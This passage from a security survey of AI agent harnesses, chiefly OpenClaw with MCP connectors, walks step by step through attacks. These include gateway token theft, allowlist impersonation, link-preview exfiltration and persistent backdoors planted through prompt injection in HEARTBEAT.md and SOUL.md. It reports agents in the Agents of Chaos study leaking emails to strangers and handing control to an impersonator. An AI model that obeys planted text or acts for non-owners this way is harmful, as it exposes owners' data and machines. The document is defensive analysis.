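One finding concerns a mandatory MCP rule that connectors sanitise tool output. The official software kit passed five malicious texts through unchanged. This is less damning than it sounds, because nobody has a reliable way to remove instructions from ordinary prose, and the rule leaves the job to the connector, which may belong to the attacker.

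Zheng and colleagues then modelled eight combinations, some pairing two different protocols and others pairing two systems that use the same one. Of 43 security requirements, 30 failed. In one case, text from an MCP tool reaches an agent that assigns work through the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A). The text leads that agent to give another agent more authority than the original grant allowed, and neither protocol keeps a complete record. The researchers chose the requirements and assumed that planted text can steer an agent, so the 30 failures show what the rules permit but don't measure how often real systems fail.

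AgentThread also records who is supposed to enforce each protection. Only one security protection, an identity check in the Agent Network Protocol, had both a responsible party and working enforcement. Zheng and colleagues found that no specification made anyone responsible for behaviour across protocols. The Snyk Labs attack shows the difficulty, because the web connector's developer is responsible for fetching pages and the file connector's developer for converting files, but neither has a duty to stop a web page from causing a file to be read.

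For two MCP connectors, this claim goes a little too far. MCP's architecture makes the host responsible for interactions between connectors, but it doesn't specify which interactions to block, so nobody can test whether a host has complied. The claim is stronger for interactions between different protocols. Zheng and colleagues examined the November 2025 version of MCP, and the list of changes since then (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes no rule about data passing between connectors. However, MCP has since removed sessions, so the finding that closing a session left its credentials valid is out of date.

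### Who should make connectors safe

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, and all five were unsuccessful. The MCP maintainers placed responsibility on the host. LangChain's developers replied that their library should pass on a connector's information unchanged. Microsoft answered that an attacker would already have to control a connector, and that its AutoGen documentation describes connectors as trusted. The company deepset, which makes Haystack, expects users to vet connectors as they would any outside service, though it agreed to explain the risk more clearly.

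The argument for leaving safety to the owner is strongest for local connectors. A malicious program on the owner's machine can do harm without a poisoned description, so the owner has to decide whether to trust it before installing it. The argument is much weaker for remote connectors, whose operators can reach the owner's files only through the model. A poisoned description can give those operators access that the owner never granted.

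Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that the protocol should label text as either explanation or instruction, and let clients keep descriptions fixed between sessions. The labels seem unlikely to help much, because an attacker would write them and models don't reliably respect such markers. Fixed descriptions are more promising, since a harness can enforce them without relying on the model's judgement.

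The harness is the best place for most of these protections, because it receives every connector's descriptions and handles every call. It can detect a changed description, keep tool names distinct and block a risky combination of connectors. It can also ask the owner to review tool calls, as MCP's maintainers recommend, but a tired owner catches little, and a call skips review if the owner has already chosen "allow always" for that tool with any arguments.

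## The gateway: the server that joins the parts

An OpenClaw agent that reads email and runs commands does both through its gateway. Someone who can log in to the gateway can give the agent orders as its owner would, without needing a malicious skill or a hidden instruction.

### What a login allows

According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the gateway authenticates the owner's apps, the part of OpenClaw that calls the model, and the machines that run commands. It also keeps a register of those machines and holds commands awaiting approval. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) adds that the gateway stores the agent's configuration and sends commands to nodes, the owner's other connected devices. A node can let the agent run commands, use a camera or read contacts.

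An app logs in with either a password or a token, which is a long random string. The owner normally also has to confirm a new device once, a step called pairing. After that, OpenClaw's maintainers treat anyone who has logged in as trusted across the whole gateway and its nodes.

Anyone who holds a token with administrator rights can message the agent, read its configuration and change its settings. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway*, administrators also get a terminal in the control panel, the web page where owners manage the gateway. The terminal opens a shell on the gateway's machine, so an intruder can run commands there without going through the model. It is on by default, but the gateway does not open it for agents that always run in a sandbox.

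*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey, attributes the risk to how closely logging in is tied to controlling what runs. An administrator can change the approval rules and the choice of sandbox through the gateway, so these settings restrain the agent but not someone who can edit them.

Teams can define roles that limit what each member's login permits. The maintainers describe these roles as guardrails for colleagues and recommend separate gateways for people who don't trust each other.

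### Why web pages can reach a local service

On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which a computer uses to contact itself. Nobody elsewhere on the internet can connect to it directly. But the code in a web page runs in the browser on the visitor's own computer. If that code opens a connection to 127.0.0.1, the connection comes from the same machine as the gateway and doesn't pass through a firewall between the computer and the internet.

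Browsers' same-origin policy stops one site's code from reading another site's responses. The gateway uses WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that both ends can send messages at any time, and the policy doesn't cover them. The browser tells the server which site opened the connection, but the server has to check this and refuse unknown sites. In January 2026, OpenClaw's gateway didn't check which site had opened a connection.

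### A link that leaked the token

CVE-2026-25253 began in the control panel, which could take a gateway address from the link that opened it. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes three operations that were each safe in isolation. The panel saved the address from the link, connected to it as soon as the page loaded, and sent the owner's stored token when it connected. An intruder could therefore get the token by getting an owner to click a link containing the address of the intruder's server.

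The token alone was of little use against a gateway on someone's laptop, because the intruder couldn't connect to it from outside. A researcher at depthfirst, a security company, solved this by making the owner's browser do the connecting:

1. The owner visits the intruder's page, which opens the control panel in a background window through a link with the intruder's address.
2. The panel connects to the intruder's server and sends it the token.
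3. Code on the page uses the token to log in to the real gateway on the owner's computer.
4. The code turns off approval prompts, moves commands out of the sandbox and runs one on the host.

The attack took milliseconds and didn't require the owner to type or approve anything. The token included the right to turn off the sandbox, so the researcher didn't need to exploit a flaw in it.

OpenClaw's developers fixed the leak in version 2026.1.29, which came out on 30 January according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). That was two days before depthfirst published its account. The owner must now confirm a new gateway address before the control panel connects to it. Updating doesn't cancel a token that has already leaked, so depthfirst advises owners who suspect a leak to replace their token.

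There is little evidence that intruders used the flaw at the time. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed a proof of concept but no active attacks as of 3 February. The next day, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. Both assessments came within days of disclosure, so they can't rule out later attacks on owners who never updated.

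### ClawJacked: guessing the password from a web page

According to depthfirst, the January patch stopped the panel from leaking the token. Web pages could still contact the gateway, and four weeks later Oasis Security published ClawJacked, an attack that needed no leaked token.

A web page opened a connection to the gateway on the visitor's computer and tried one password after another. The gateway normally limited failed logins, but it exempted local connections and didn't log their failures. In Oasis Security's tests, code in a browser made hundreds of guesses per second, enough to get through a large password dictionary in minutes.

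Once the page had the password, it registered itself as a new device. The gateway normally asked the owner to confirm a pairing, but it approved local devices automatically. The page then had administrator rights and could query the agent, read the logs and run commands on any paired node that allowed them.

Both exemptions make sense for the owner's command-line tool and desktop app, which connect locally. An owner would find it irritating to be locked out of their own machine or asked to approve it. The developers had apparently not considered that a stranger's web page could also connect locally.

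The attack worked against passwords that people choose. Hundreds of guesses per second would not be enough to find a long random token, which OpenClaw's setup now generates by default.

OpenClaw's developers released a fix in version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report. Login attempts from a browser now always count towards the limit, even if the browser is on the same machine as the gateway. OpenClaw's sample configuration locks out a caller for five minutes after ten failures in a minute. This limits a web page to fewer than 3,000 guesses a day. Before the fix, ClawJacked could make that many in seconds. A public website also has to be on the gateway's list of permitted sites to connect.

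By default, the gateway automatically approves pairing for local connections it trusts. A program on the owner's machine that knows the shared password can also gain wider rights without a prompt. Owners can turn this off and confirm every device themselves.

### Three flaws that made one attack

An intruder could also have obtained the token through the agent itself. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University reconstructed this attack from the code changes that fixed three flaws in February 2026.

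The attack starts when planted text gets the model to make a tool call that gives the intruder's server as the gateway address. Some OpenClaw tools accepted a gateway address so that they could work with a gateway on another machine. The code connected to whatever address it received and sent the token as it connected, so a single attempt gave the intruder the token.

The intruder then logged in to the real gateway and used a function that forwards commands to nodes. One of these commands could rewrite the list of approved programs, so the intruder could add a program that the node would later run without asking the owner.

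| Part of OpenClaw | What its developers assumed | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Code that sends messages | Whatever calls this code supplies a legitimate gateway address | Ignore the supplied address on this route and use the configured one |
| Tools available to the model | The model will name only safe addresses | Accept only the local gateway or a remote one the owner has configured |
| Function that forwards commands to nodes | Anyone allowed to run commands may also change the approval rules | Refuse to forward commands that read or change those rules |

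Each assumption is reasonable if everyone involved is honest. Internal code has to trust its callers to some extent, and a tool that can contact a remote gateway is useful to an owner who has one. The last assumption is the easiest to defend, because an owner who can run any command gains nothing by editing the list of approved ones. It fails when an intruder has the login and only the list limits which commands they can run.

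Reviewers who checked these parts separately might have rated each problem as moderate. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that no single check covered the whole path from the model's tool call to the command on the owner's machine. They recommend a shared policy check based on both who started a request and what is being requested, and a separate, more trusted way to change approval rules.

They call the result unauthenticated remote code execution, meaning an outsider with no login can run code on the machine. The intruder does start without a login, but the attack also requires that the planted text work on the model and that the intruder be able to reach the gateway with the stolen token. On a laptop that accepts only local connections, the intruder would still need something like depthfirst's browser trick.

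The fix to the forwarding function also leaves open another way to change the approval rules. In the January attack, depthfirst used an administrator's token to run the gateway's own command for changing them. Keeping the token from reaching the wrong server is therefore the more important fix.

Suwansathit and colleagues cite the advisory GHSA-g8p2 for the tool-call flaw, but GCVE's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) shows that this identifier belongs to CVE-2026-25253. The two flaws are easy to confuse because both send the token to an address an intruder supplies. CVE-2026-25253 requires the owner to open a link or web page, while the tool-call flaw requires the model to make a tool call.

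### How gateways end up on the internet

Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw is exposed by default. Techzine reports that, according to the security company SecurityScorecard, the gateway listens by default at 0.0.0.0, meaning on every network connection the machine has. Oasis Security describes the default as local only, as does Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*.

The address the gateway listens on depends on how the owner installs it. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a regular installation uses the loopback address, while container images use an exposed one. OpenClaw's settings page seems to contradict this, as it describes a container whose gateway is unreachable from outside until the owner changes the address. Owners who use containers would do well to check the actual setting, and OpenClaw has an audit command that looks for risky configurations.

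Many owners expose the gateway deliberately so they can use their assistant from anywhere. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a report for the security company Bitsight, Cruz describes how owners rent a cloud server, open the gateway to the internet and run into an error about insecure connections. A common workaround was a setting that removed the device check. The gateway still required a token or password, but it accepted the single letter "a".

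Other owners put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives connections from the internet and passes them to a service on the same machine. The gateway then treated every visitor's connection as local, much as it did with ClawJacked, and could let strangers in without a login.

MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes a case from 25 January in which a researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels. The researcher could read credentials for connected services from the configuration. The researcher also got the agent to provide administrator access inside its container by typing requests into the chat window.

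Mynavi's *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026) reports similar findings by security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who obtained an Anthropic API key, a Telegram bot token, Slack credentials and private conversations from unprotected panels. O'Reilly blamed reverse proxies and advised owners to set a password or specify which proxies the gateway should trust, so that it no longer treats outside visitors as local.

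When OpenClaw took its present name at the end of January, it removed the option to run without a login. The option has since returned for local use, but setup doesn't offer it, and the gateway requires a login whenever it listens beyond the loopback address.

### How many are exposed

Companies that scan the internet have published very different totals. Constantinescu (2026) reports SecurityScorecard's February count in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. A later Censys figure comes from longform.social, a weaker source. Cyera gives May totals from Shodan and ZoomEye, two search engines for internet-connected devices.

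| Scanner | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Web pages with the control panel's title | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct installations found in daily scans of the default port | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | Reported 12 February | Installations facing the internet | More than 135,000 |
| Censys | 31 March | Live installations identified by their responses | 63,070 |
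| Shodan | May | Publicly accessible installations | More than 65,000 |
| ZoomEye | May | Publicly accessible installations | More than 180,000 |

The two May figures add up to about 245,000, but this total counts a machine twice if both search engines found it. The true number could be close to ZoomEye's total, or lower if ZoomEye's list includes installations that had already gone offline.

The count depends heavily on the search method. Censys searched in January for panels titled Clawdbot or Moltbot, so it missed any that already had the OpenClaw name. Bitsight looked only at port 18789, the gateway's usual port, and its total includes installations that were online for a single day. On the same day that Constantinescu reported 135,000, Mynavi reported a Shodan search that found 4,765.

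These differences also make it hard to tell whether exposure is rising or falling. longform.social compares SecurityScorecard's 135,000 with the later Censys figure and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. Censys's own figures suggest that exposure nearly tripled between January and March. Neither comparison is sound, because the first mixes two companies' methods and Censys appears to have changed its method between counts.

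*ASTELD* gives a secondhand figure of about 500,000 for late March, far above the others for that spring. Censys found in July that exposed AI tools had risen by more than 60% in nine months, according to *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026), but that finding covers AI tools in general, not OpenClaw specifically.

An exposed gateway is not necessarily exploitable. Censys found that most of the installations it could see still required a token. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flagged 35.4% of observed deployments as vulnerable, while the estimate in *ASTELD* implies that around 3% were directly exploitable through known flaws. These counts leave out people at risk from browser attacks, since CVE-2026-25253 and ClawJacked both worked on gateways that no scanner could find.

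Fixes released quickly help only the owners who install them. Techzine reports that most installations in SecurityScorecard's February data ran older versions. Bitsight saw the number of Moltbot installations grow after the project was renamed OpenClaw, and Moltbot could still run without a login.

An intruder can make use of an exposed gateway without a password. The Hacker News describes a flaw, fixed on 14 February, that let outsiders write text into the gateway's log by sending WebSocket requests to the gateway. The agent reads this log when it investigates a problem, so the text could act as a prompt injection. Eye Security, which described the flaw, expected it to influence the agent's decisions rather than give an intruder immediate control.

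Intruders look for these servers. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on the gateway's port and received the first probes within minutes. Some intruders tried prompt injection, but the more sophisticated ones bypassed the model and sent the gateway commands that matched functions in its code. A decoy run for the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded only 52 queries for OpenClaw and other AI tools between 10 March and 13 April, or one or two a day.

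## Messaging apps as the owner's remote control

An owner who sends an agent orders from a phone usually doesn't log in to the gateway. The gateway relies on the messaging app to identify the sender and on the channel adapter to interpret what the app reports. An intruder whose messages are accepted as the owner's needs no gateway token or password.

### From chat message to order

On Telegram, the owner creates a bot, an account controlled by software. Telegram issues a token for the bot, and the owner pastes it into OpenClaw's settings so that the gateway can send and receive messages through that account.

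The gateway can poll Telegram, contacting it repeatedly to collect new messages, or it can use a webhook, where Telegram sends each message to a web address the owner has supplied. Polling is the default, according to OpenClaw's *Telegram*. It is also safer, because the gateway opens the connection itself and outsiders have no address to send forged messages to.

The adapter checks the sender and assigns the message to a session (one conversation with its own history). The agent's reply goes back to the same app. Sessions keep conversations apart for convenience, but they are not a security barrier. According to OpenClaw's trust model, an agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can by default read and search every session on the gateway, including other people's.

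OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* rates the remaining risk of token theft as high, because the tokens are stored unencrypted on disk. A thief with a Telegram bot token can pose as the agent and send the owner false replies, but can't use the token to pose as the owner. Taking over the owner's Telegram account is worse, because OpenClaw can send its approval prompts to that account. An intruder could then tell the agent to run a command and approve it.

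### A separate account or the owner's own

A Telegram bot has its own identity and receives only what people send to it, plus some or all of the messages in groups it has joined. With WhatsApp, the owner instead links the gateway to an account by scanning a QR code. That account can use either the owner's personal number or a separate one, which OpenClaw recommends where possible.

If the owner uses a personal number, OpenClaw's setup creates an allowlist that includes that number, and the owner gives orders by messaging themselves. The allowlist limits who can give orders, but the harness is still connected to an account that friends, colleagues and strangers write to. An intruder who takes over the harness could reply to them as the owner.

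Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes an owner who asks an agent to read all their Telegram messages and list what needs doing. The agent then treats a link from an unknown sender the same way as a message from family. A separate account for the agent is better unless the owner needs it to read personal chats.

### Direct messages, groups and pairing codes

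OpenClaw applies different rules to direct messages and groups. These are the defaults on Telegram:

| | Direct messages | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before the owner changes anything | New senders need the owner's approval | The agent ignores all groups |
| Who can give orders | Approved senders | Permitted senders in a permitted group, if they mention the bot |
| Other text the model may read | Earlier messages in the chat | Up to 50 recent messages, possibly from people who can't give orders |

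OpenClaw calls its approval step for direct messages pairing. An unknown sender receives an eight-character code, and OpenClaw does not process their message until the owner approves the request, according to OpenClaw's *Pairing*. The code expires after an hour. On WhatsApp, OpenClaw holds at most three pending requests per account, which stops a stranger from overwhelming the owner with requests.

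Anyone who messages the bot gets a pairing code. The code only identifies which request to approve and does not work as a password, so the owner should get it from the person directly, for example by phone. OpenClaw's threat model rates intercepting codes as a medium risk. A simpler attack is to message the bot to get a code, then claim to be a colleague with a new phone and ask the owner to approve it.

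If a Telegram bot has no command owner yet, the first person approved to chat with it becomes one and can use owner-only commands and approve the agent's commands. Someone who tests a new bot from a friend's phone could give the friend those rights. For a bot with one owner, OpenClaw advises listing the owner's account number in the settings instead of relying on pairing. Since version 2026.2.25, approval in a direct chat no longer carries over to groups.

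These rules work only if adapters apply them correctly. NVD's *CVE-2026-22170 Detail* describes a flaw in OpenClaw's optional plug-in for BlueBubbles, which connects to Apple's iMessage. If the allowlist was empty, neither pairing nor the allowlist blocked anyone. An owner could easily have left the list empty, believing this would block everyone. OpenClaw's Telegram adapter, by contrast, rejects a configuration that turns on the allowlist but leaves it empty.

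### Names that anyone can take

Messaging platforms usually identify a sender by a permanent account ID that the platform assigns and a name that the user picks and can change later. In early 2026, many of OpenClaw's adapters accepted either one as a match for the allowlist.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace the error in the adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations can host themselves. Suppose the owner allows "alice", meaning the user whose permanent identifier is alice. The adapter first compared "alice" with the sender's identifier. If they didn't match, it compared "alice" with the sender's display name, which any user can change without special rights.

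| Sender | Permanent identifier | Display name | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | alice | Alice Smith | Accepted | Accepted |
| A stranger | mallory | Mallory | Refused | Refused |
| The same stranger after a name change | mallory | alice | Accepted | Refused |

To fix this, the developers deleted the comparison with the display name. They also removed "name" from the list of possible match types, so any leftover code that relied on a name match would fail to compile.

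Telegram's version of the flaw didn't require an impersonator to act at the right moment. Telegram gives each account a permanent number and lets its user register a unique username, such as @alice, which the user can later give up. If an owner had allowed @alice and Alice released the name, whoever registered it next could give the agent orders.

OpenClaw's developers had deliberately allowed senders to be approved by username. An automated test confirmed that a sender with a permitted username could get through, and the fix reversed the test's expected result. The setup process now asks for account numbers only. For older configurations, OpenClaw has a repair command that looks up each username and replaces it with the matching account number. This is a sensible way to avoid locking people out, but the owner should check the results. If a username already belongs to someone new, the command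 could make that person's access permanent.

Suwansathit and colleagues count thirteen advisories with this cause, in adapters for services that also include Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix and iMessage. Different developers wrote the adapters, each following one platform's conventions, and OpenClaw had no shared code for identifying senders. A readable name is the obvious thing to put in an allowlist, so developers kept choosing it.

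Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a shared identity check would have prevented all thirteen. It would have made the question harder to overlook, but someone would still have had to specify the permanent field for each platform, and an error in the shared code could have affected every adapter at once. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* (2026) counts more than 60 allowlist bypasses across more than 20 messaging platforms by mid-March. That total is larger partly because it includes bypasses with other causes, such as missing webhook checks.

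A permanent identifier shows which account sent a message, but someone else may be holding the phone. OpenClaw's threat model still rates impersonation of permitted senders as a medium risk because some channels remain vulnerable to tricks such as faking a phone number.

### Webhooks and the proxy exception

Even an allowlist of permanent account numbers is useless if an outsider can forge the whole message. Anyone who finds a webhook's address can send it a request that names the owner as the sender. The adapter therefore needs to verify that each request came from the messaging platform.

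Many platforms sign each request they send to the adapter. The platform computes a short code from the request's content and a secret it shares with the adapter. The adapter repeats the calculation and refuses the request if the codes differ. An outsider without the secret can't produce a valid code or alter a signed message unnoticed. Telegram uses the simpler method of including a secret token with each request.

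Ten of the advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues examined describe webhooks that didn't check this proof. Some adapters had no check, and others skipped it for requests that came from the same machine or through a proxy.

Owners often put a reverse proxy in front of a webhook so that the platform can reach it from the internet. Every request then looks local, as with the gateway's login, so the exception for local requests turns off the check for everyone.

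The exception for Twilio, a service that connects software to phone calls and text messages, was an option documented as "less secure". That description understates the risk, because the setting lets strangers forge messages. The developers fixed the flaw by deleting the exception, so the adapter checks every request, wherever it seems to come from.

### When the real owner sends the wrong text

An owner might forward a long message from a family group to their agent for a summary. The forwarded message arrives with the owner's correct account number and signature, but a stranger may have written the text and included an instruction for the agent to send out a file. Palo Alto Networks gives the example of an attack hidden in a "Good morning" message forwarded on WhatsApp or Signal.

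Attachments carry the same risk. So does a shared contact card if the adapter passes its text to the model, because whoever made the card chose the text in the name field. Quoted replies and group history can include text from people the allowlist excludes. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its Telegram allowlists mainly control who can trigger the agent and do not fully filter the surrounding text.

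An adapter can also give outside text more authority than it should have. Suwansathit and colleagues cite an advisory in which OpenClaw added information about a Slack channel to the system prompt. Someone able to edit that information could have put an instruction in the prompt without sending the agent a message.

OpenClaw labels some of this material. For example, it presents voice note transcripts to the model as untrusted, machine-generated text. These labels help, but they have the same limits as any other marker inside a context window. An owner can reduce the risk further by forwarding doubtful messages to an agent with no tools.

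### Link previews that carry data out

Many messaging apps fetch any link that appears in a chat so that they can show its title and a picture. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, passed on a warning from the security researcher Johann Rehberger that this feature could leak data from chatbots in Slack and Discord. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* shows how the attack applies to OpenClaw on Telegram:

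1. The agent reads a web page or other text that contains a planted instruction.
2. The instruction makes the model write a link to the attacker's website and add private data, such as an API key, to the end of the address.
3. The agent sends the link to the owner in an ordinary reply.
4. The messaging app fetches the address to build a preview, and the attacker reads the data in the website's log.

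The attack works even if the owner clicks nothing, and deleting the message afterwards doesn't help because the attacker already has the data. The attack needs no command, so command approval rules don't apply. A sandbox without network access may not stop it, because the gateway sends the reply and the messaging service can make the request to the attacker's site.

PromptArmor found OpenClaw vulnerable in its default Telegram configuration. Owners can turn off link previews with a single setting, but OpenClaw's documentation still lists them as on by default. Slack also lets the software that posts a message opt out of previews. With previews off, only the older form of the attack remains, in which the owner has to click the link. Off would be a better default, since previews add very little to a chat with an agent.

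### What end-to-end encryption protects

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at either end of a conversation can read the messages. Neither the company that runs the app nor anyone who intercepts the traffic can read them in transit.

When an owner messages an agent over an end-to-end encrypted app, the agent is one of the ends. Palo Alto Networks points out that the agent needs the decrypted message to act on it, so the protection stops at the harness. The harness may then save the text in a session history and send it to the company that hosts the model. An intruder on the owner's machine could read that history without breaking any encryption. Encryption also doesn't make a message safe to act on, since it protects planted instructions in transit as well as genuine requests.

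### Agents of Chaos

In the best-known test of agents that take orders through chat, the agents dealt with people who weren't their owners. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February trying to break six OpenClaw agents, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, kept its memory between conversations, and took part in a shared Discord server. The agents also managed email accounts.

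The agents had no tool restrictions and could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also rewrite their own instructions. Shapira and colleagues report at least ten significant security breaches. They were testing whether serious failures could happen and did not try to measure how often they do.

Many of these incidents began with a simple request. Two agents ran commands, listed files and transferred data for researchers who had no connection to the agents' owner. A researcher who pretended to be in a hurry got another agent to list the senders and subjects of 124 emails, and then to provide the text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher.

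In another test, an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email but disclosed it when someone asked for the whole email. The number belonged to an invented person. The agent seems to have recognised that the first request was sensitive without checking whether its answer to the second contained the same information.

A test of display names showed a problem similar to the adapter flaw. A researcher changed their Discord name to that of the agent's owner. In the channel where they had already talked, the agent noticed that the account number was unchanged and refused to treat the researcher as the owner. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation. This time it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative control.

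This time the model made the same mistake as the adapters' code. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions. That would help, but the model would still have to make the comparison. A check in the harness is stronger, because nothing said in a conversation can change its result.

The agents also had successes. They refused to help with forged emails, and two of them correctly identified an attempt to trick them. Their reasoning in that case was poor, though, because the message claimed that their owner's Discord account had been compromised, and they checked by asking that same account.

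### Was the test fair?

Peter Steinberger replied on OpenClaw's blog that the researchers had run the software with administrator rights, guardrails disabled and no sandboxing, then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". He added that OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent. People who share an agent also share its tools, by design.

The first complaint is only partly right. The original paper disclosed the administrator rights and the lack of tool restrictions, and described them as the researchers' choices for the project, but it didn't say that the set-up went against OpenClaw's security advice. In the revised version, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and call the set-up a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system". The abstract still refers to "realistic deployment settings", which is hard to reconcile with that description.

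The complaint about sandboxing also needs qualifying, because the virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' own computers but couldn't protect the email and files the agents had been given to manage. Unrestricted commands are closer to normal use than either side suggests. The revised paper contrasts them with OpenClaw's default settings, but OpenClaw runs commands without approval prompts by default.

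Steinberger's second point is stronger. The researchers let people who were not the owner talk to agents with powerful tools, and OpenClaw's defaults now make that difficult. An allowlist containing only the owner's account number would have blocked the person using a false display name and the requests for email that came through Discord. The study is good evidence of what can happen when an owner shares an agent with people they don't trust, but weak evidence about a private assistant with one user.

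But people do want to share agents. An earlier version of OpenClaw's security guidance assumed a single user, but the documentation now also supports group chats and teams whose members trust each other. Even colleagues who trust each other shouldn't read each other's medical or salary emails, and the agents in the study were bad at deciding who should see what. An intruder who stole one account would also get the whole team's access to the agent.

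Steinberger recommends sandboxing and separate agents with separate credentials for groups with different levels of trust. This is sound advice because these measures limit what an agent can disclose even if the model misjudges a request.

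## How a hijacked agent stays hijacked and infects others

In *Agents of Chaos*, the researcher who used the owner's display name got the agent to delete the files that held its memory and instructions. An intruder who wanted to keep control would rewrite those files instead. A planted instruction normally loses its effect when the conversation ends, but it lasts if the agent copies it somewhere the harness will read again.

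### Files the harness loads again

An OpenClaw agent has a workspace, a folder of plain text files that it can edit. AGENTS.md contains its working instructions, SOUL.md describes its character and limits, and HEARTBEAT.md lists tasks to repeat. Other files hold its memories. OpenClaw loads the standing instructions into the system prompt of each new session. This means the agent can still follow a preference a week after its owner stated it, but a stranger's text can become permanent in the same way.

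McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, demonstrated this with a malicious web page. When a user asked for a summary of the page, a planted instruction made the agent run a script that added lines to HEARTBEAT.md, a file the agent worked through every 30 minutes by default. The added lines made it contact the researchers' server each time for new orders. One order made the agent send them all the API keys and messaging tokens, which OpenClaw kept unencrypted in a single file. In a simpler test, a planted instruction changed the agent's memories, and it then wrote only in capital letters in every session.

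McCauley and colleagues draw an analogy to an old rule in computer security, that a program should not be able to modify its own instructions while it runs. They suggest that the user approve any change to the agent's skills, tools or system prompt. This seems practical for standing instructions, which rarely change. But if memories needed the same approval, an agent that takes notes all day would send the user far too many approval requests.

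### The Zenity Labs backdoor

Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes a more complete attack from February 2026. In the scenario, an employee runs OpenClaw with GPT-5.2 on a Windows workstation and connects it to the company's Slack and Google Workspace. The attacker only needs to get the agent to read one document.

| Stage | Permission that made it possible |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a document with ordinary business text at the top and a planted instruction further down | Access to documents that other people write |
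| The agent connects itself to a Telegram bot the intruder has prepared, and adds the intruder's account to the allowlist | The ability to change its own settings |
| The intruder sends orders over Telegram to find files, copy them out and delete them | The ability to run commands and handle files as the owner, without approval |
| The agent creates a Windows task that rewrites SOUL.md every two minutes | The ability to schedule programs on the computer, and write access to SOUL.md |

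After the second stage, sender checks no longer helped, because the intruder was now an approved sender. The lines added to SOUL.md made the agent fetch further instructions from a website the intruder controlled. Removing the Telegram bot would therefore not have ended the attack, and SOUL.md would have stayed repaired for two minutes at most. The researchers also had the agent install Sliver, a conventional remote-control program, after which an intruder would no longer have needed the agent.

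None of this required a software flaw. Zenity Labs withheld the planted text and gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. The researchers also write that changing the model would make little difference, but they give no figures, and later tests have found large differences between models.

### What OpenClaw has changed since

OpenClaw's developers have done the most about the second stage. In April they extended the guard on the agent's settings tool to cover sandbox, plug-in and MCP settings (GitHub, *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc*). Days later, version 2026.4.23 replaced the guard's outdated list of protected settings with a short list of permitted ones (GitHub, *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, 2026). After that, the agent could change little beyond its prompt, its model and whether people in a group must mention it to get a response.

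That tool can no longer write settings, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. An agent that wants a change now asks a separate system agent, which accepts only a fixed set of operations. For a restricted agent, a person has to approve the exact change with a button or a command, not by typing "yes" in the chat. The request expires after ten minutes.

An agent with full access, which the default settings can give, can make permitted changes without approval. Owners can require approval for these agents too, through OpenClaw's `autoApproveChanges` setting. Even then, an agent that can run any command on the host could edit the settings file directly, so the new procedure mainly protects owners who have also restricted commands.

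The last stage is harder to block with a single setting. For agents that handle untrusted content, OpenClaw advises turning off its scheduling tool, whose jobs keep running after the chat that created them. Turning it off would not have stopped Zenity Labs, which scheduled its task through Windows. Confining the agent's file tools to its workspace would not have protected SOUL.md, because that file is inside the workspace. OpenClaw's sandbox would have protected the file, since by default sandboxed tools cannot reach the real workspace.

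### Text that waits in a log

An intruder can also leave an instruction where the agent will read it later, such as the gateway log it checks when something goes wrong. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that when a connection closed early, the gateway logged details the connecting program had given about itself, such as its name and the site it came from. The gateway copied up to nearly 14,800 characters of this text without checking it.

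Eye Security disguised its planted text as another log entry, but the agent recognised it and warned of a possible injection. Although the text reached the model, the researchers never got an agent to obey it reliably. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22438* reports that the gateway has removed control characters from these values and shortened them since version 2026.2.13, but still advises treating logs as untrusted.

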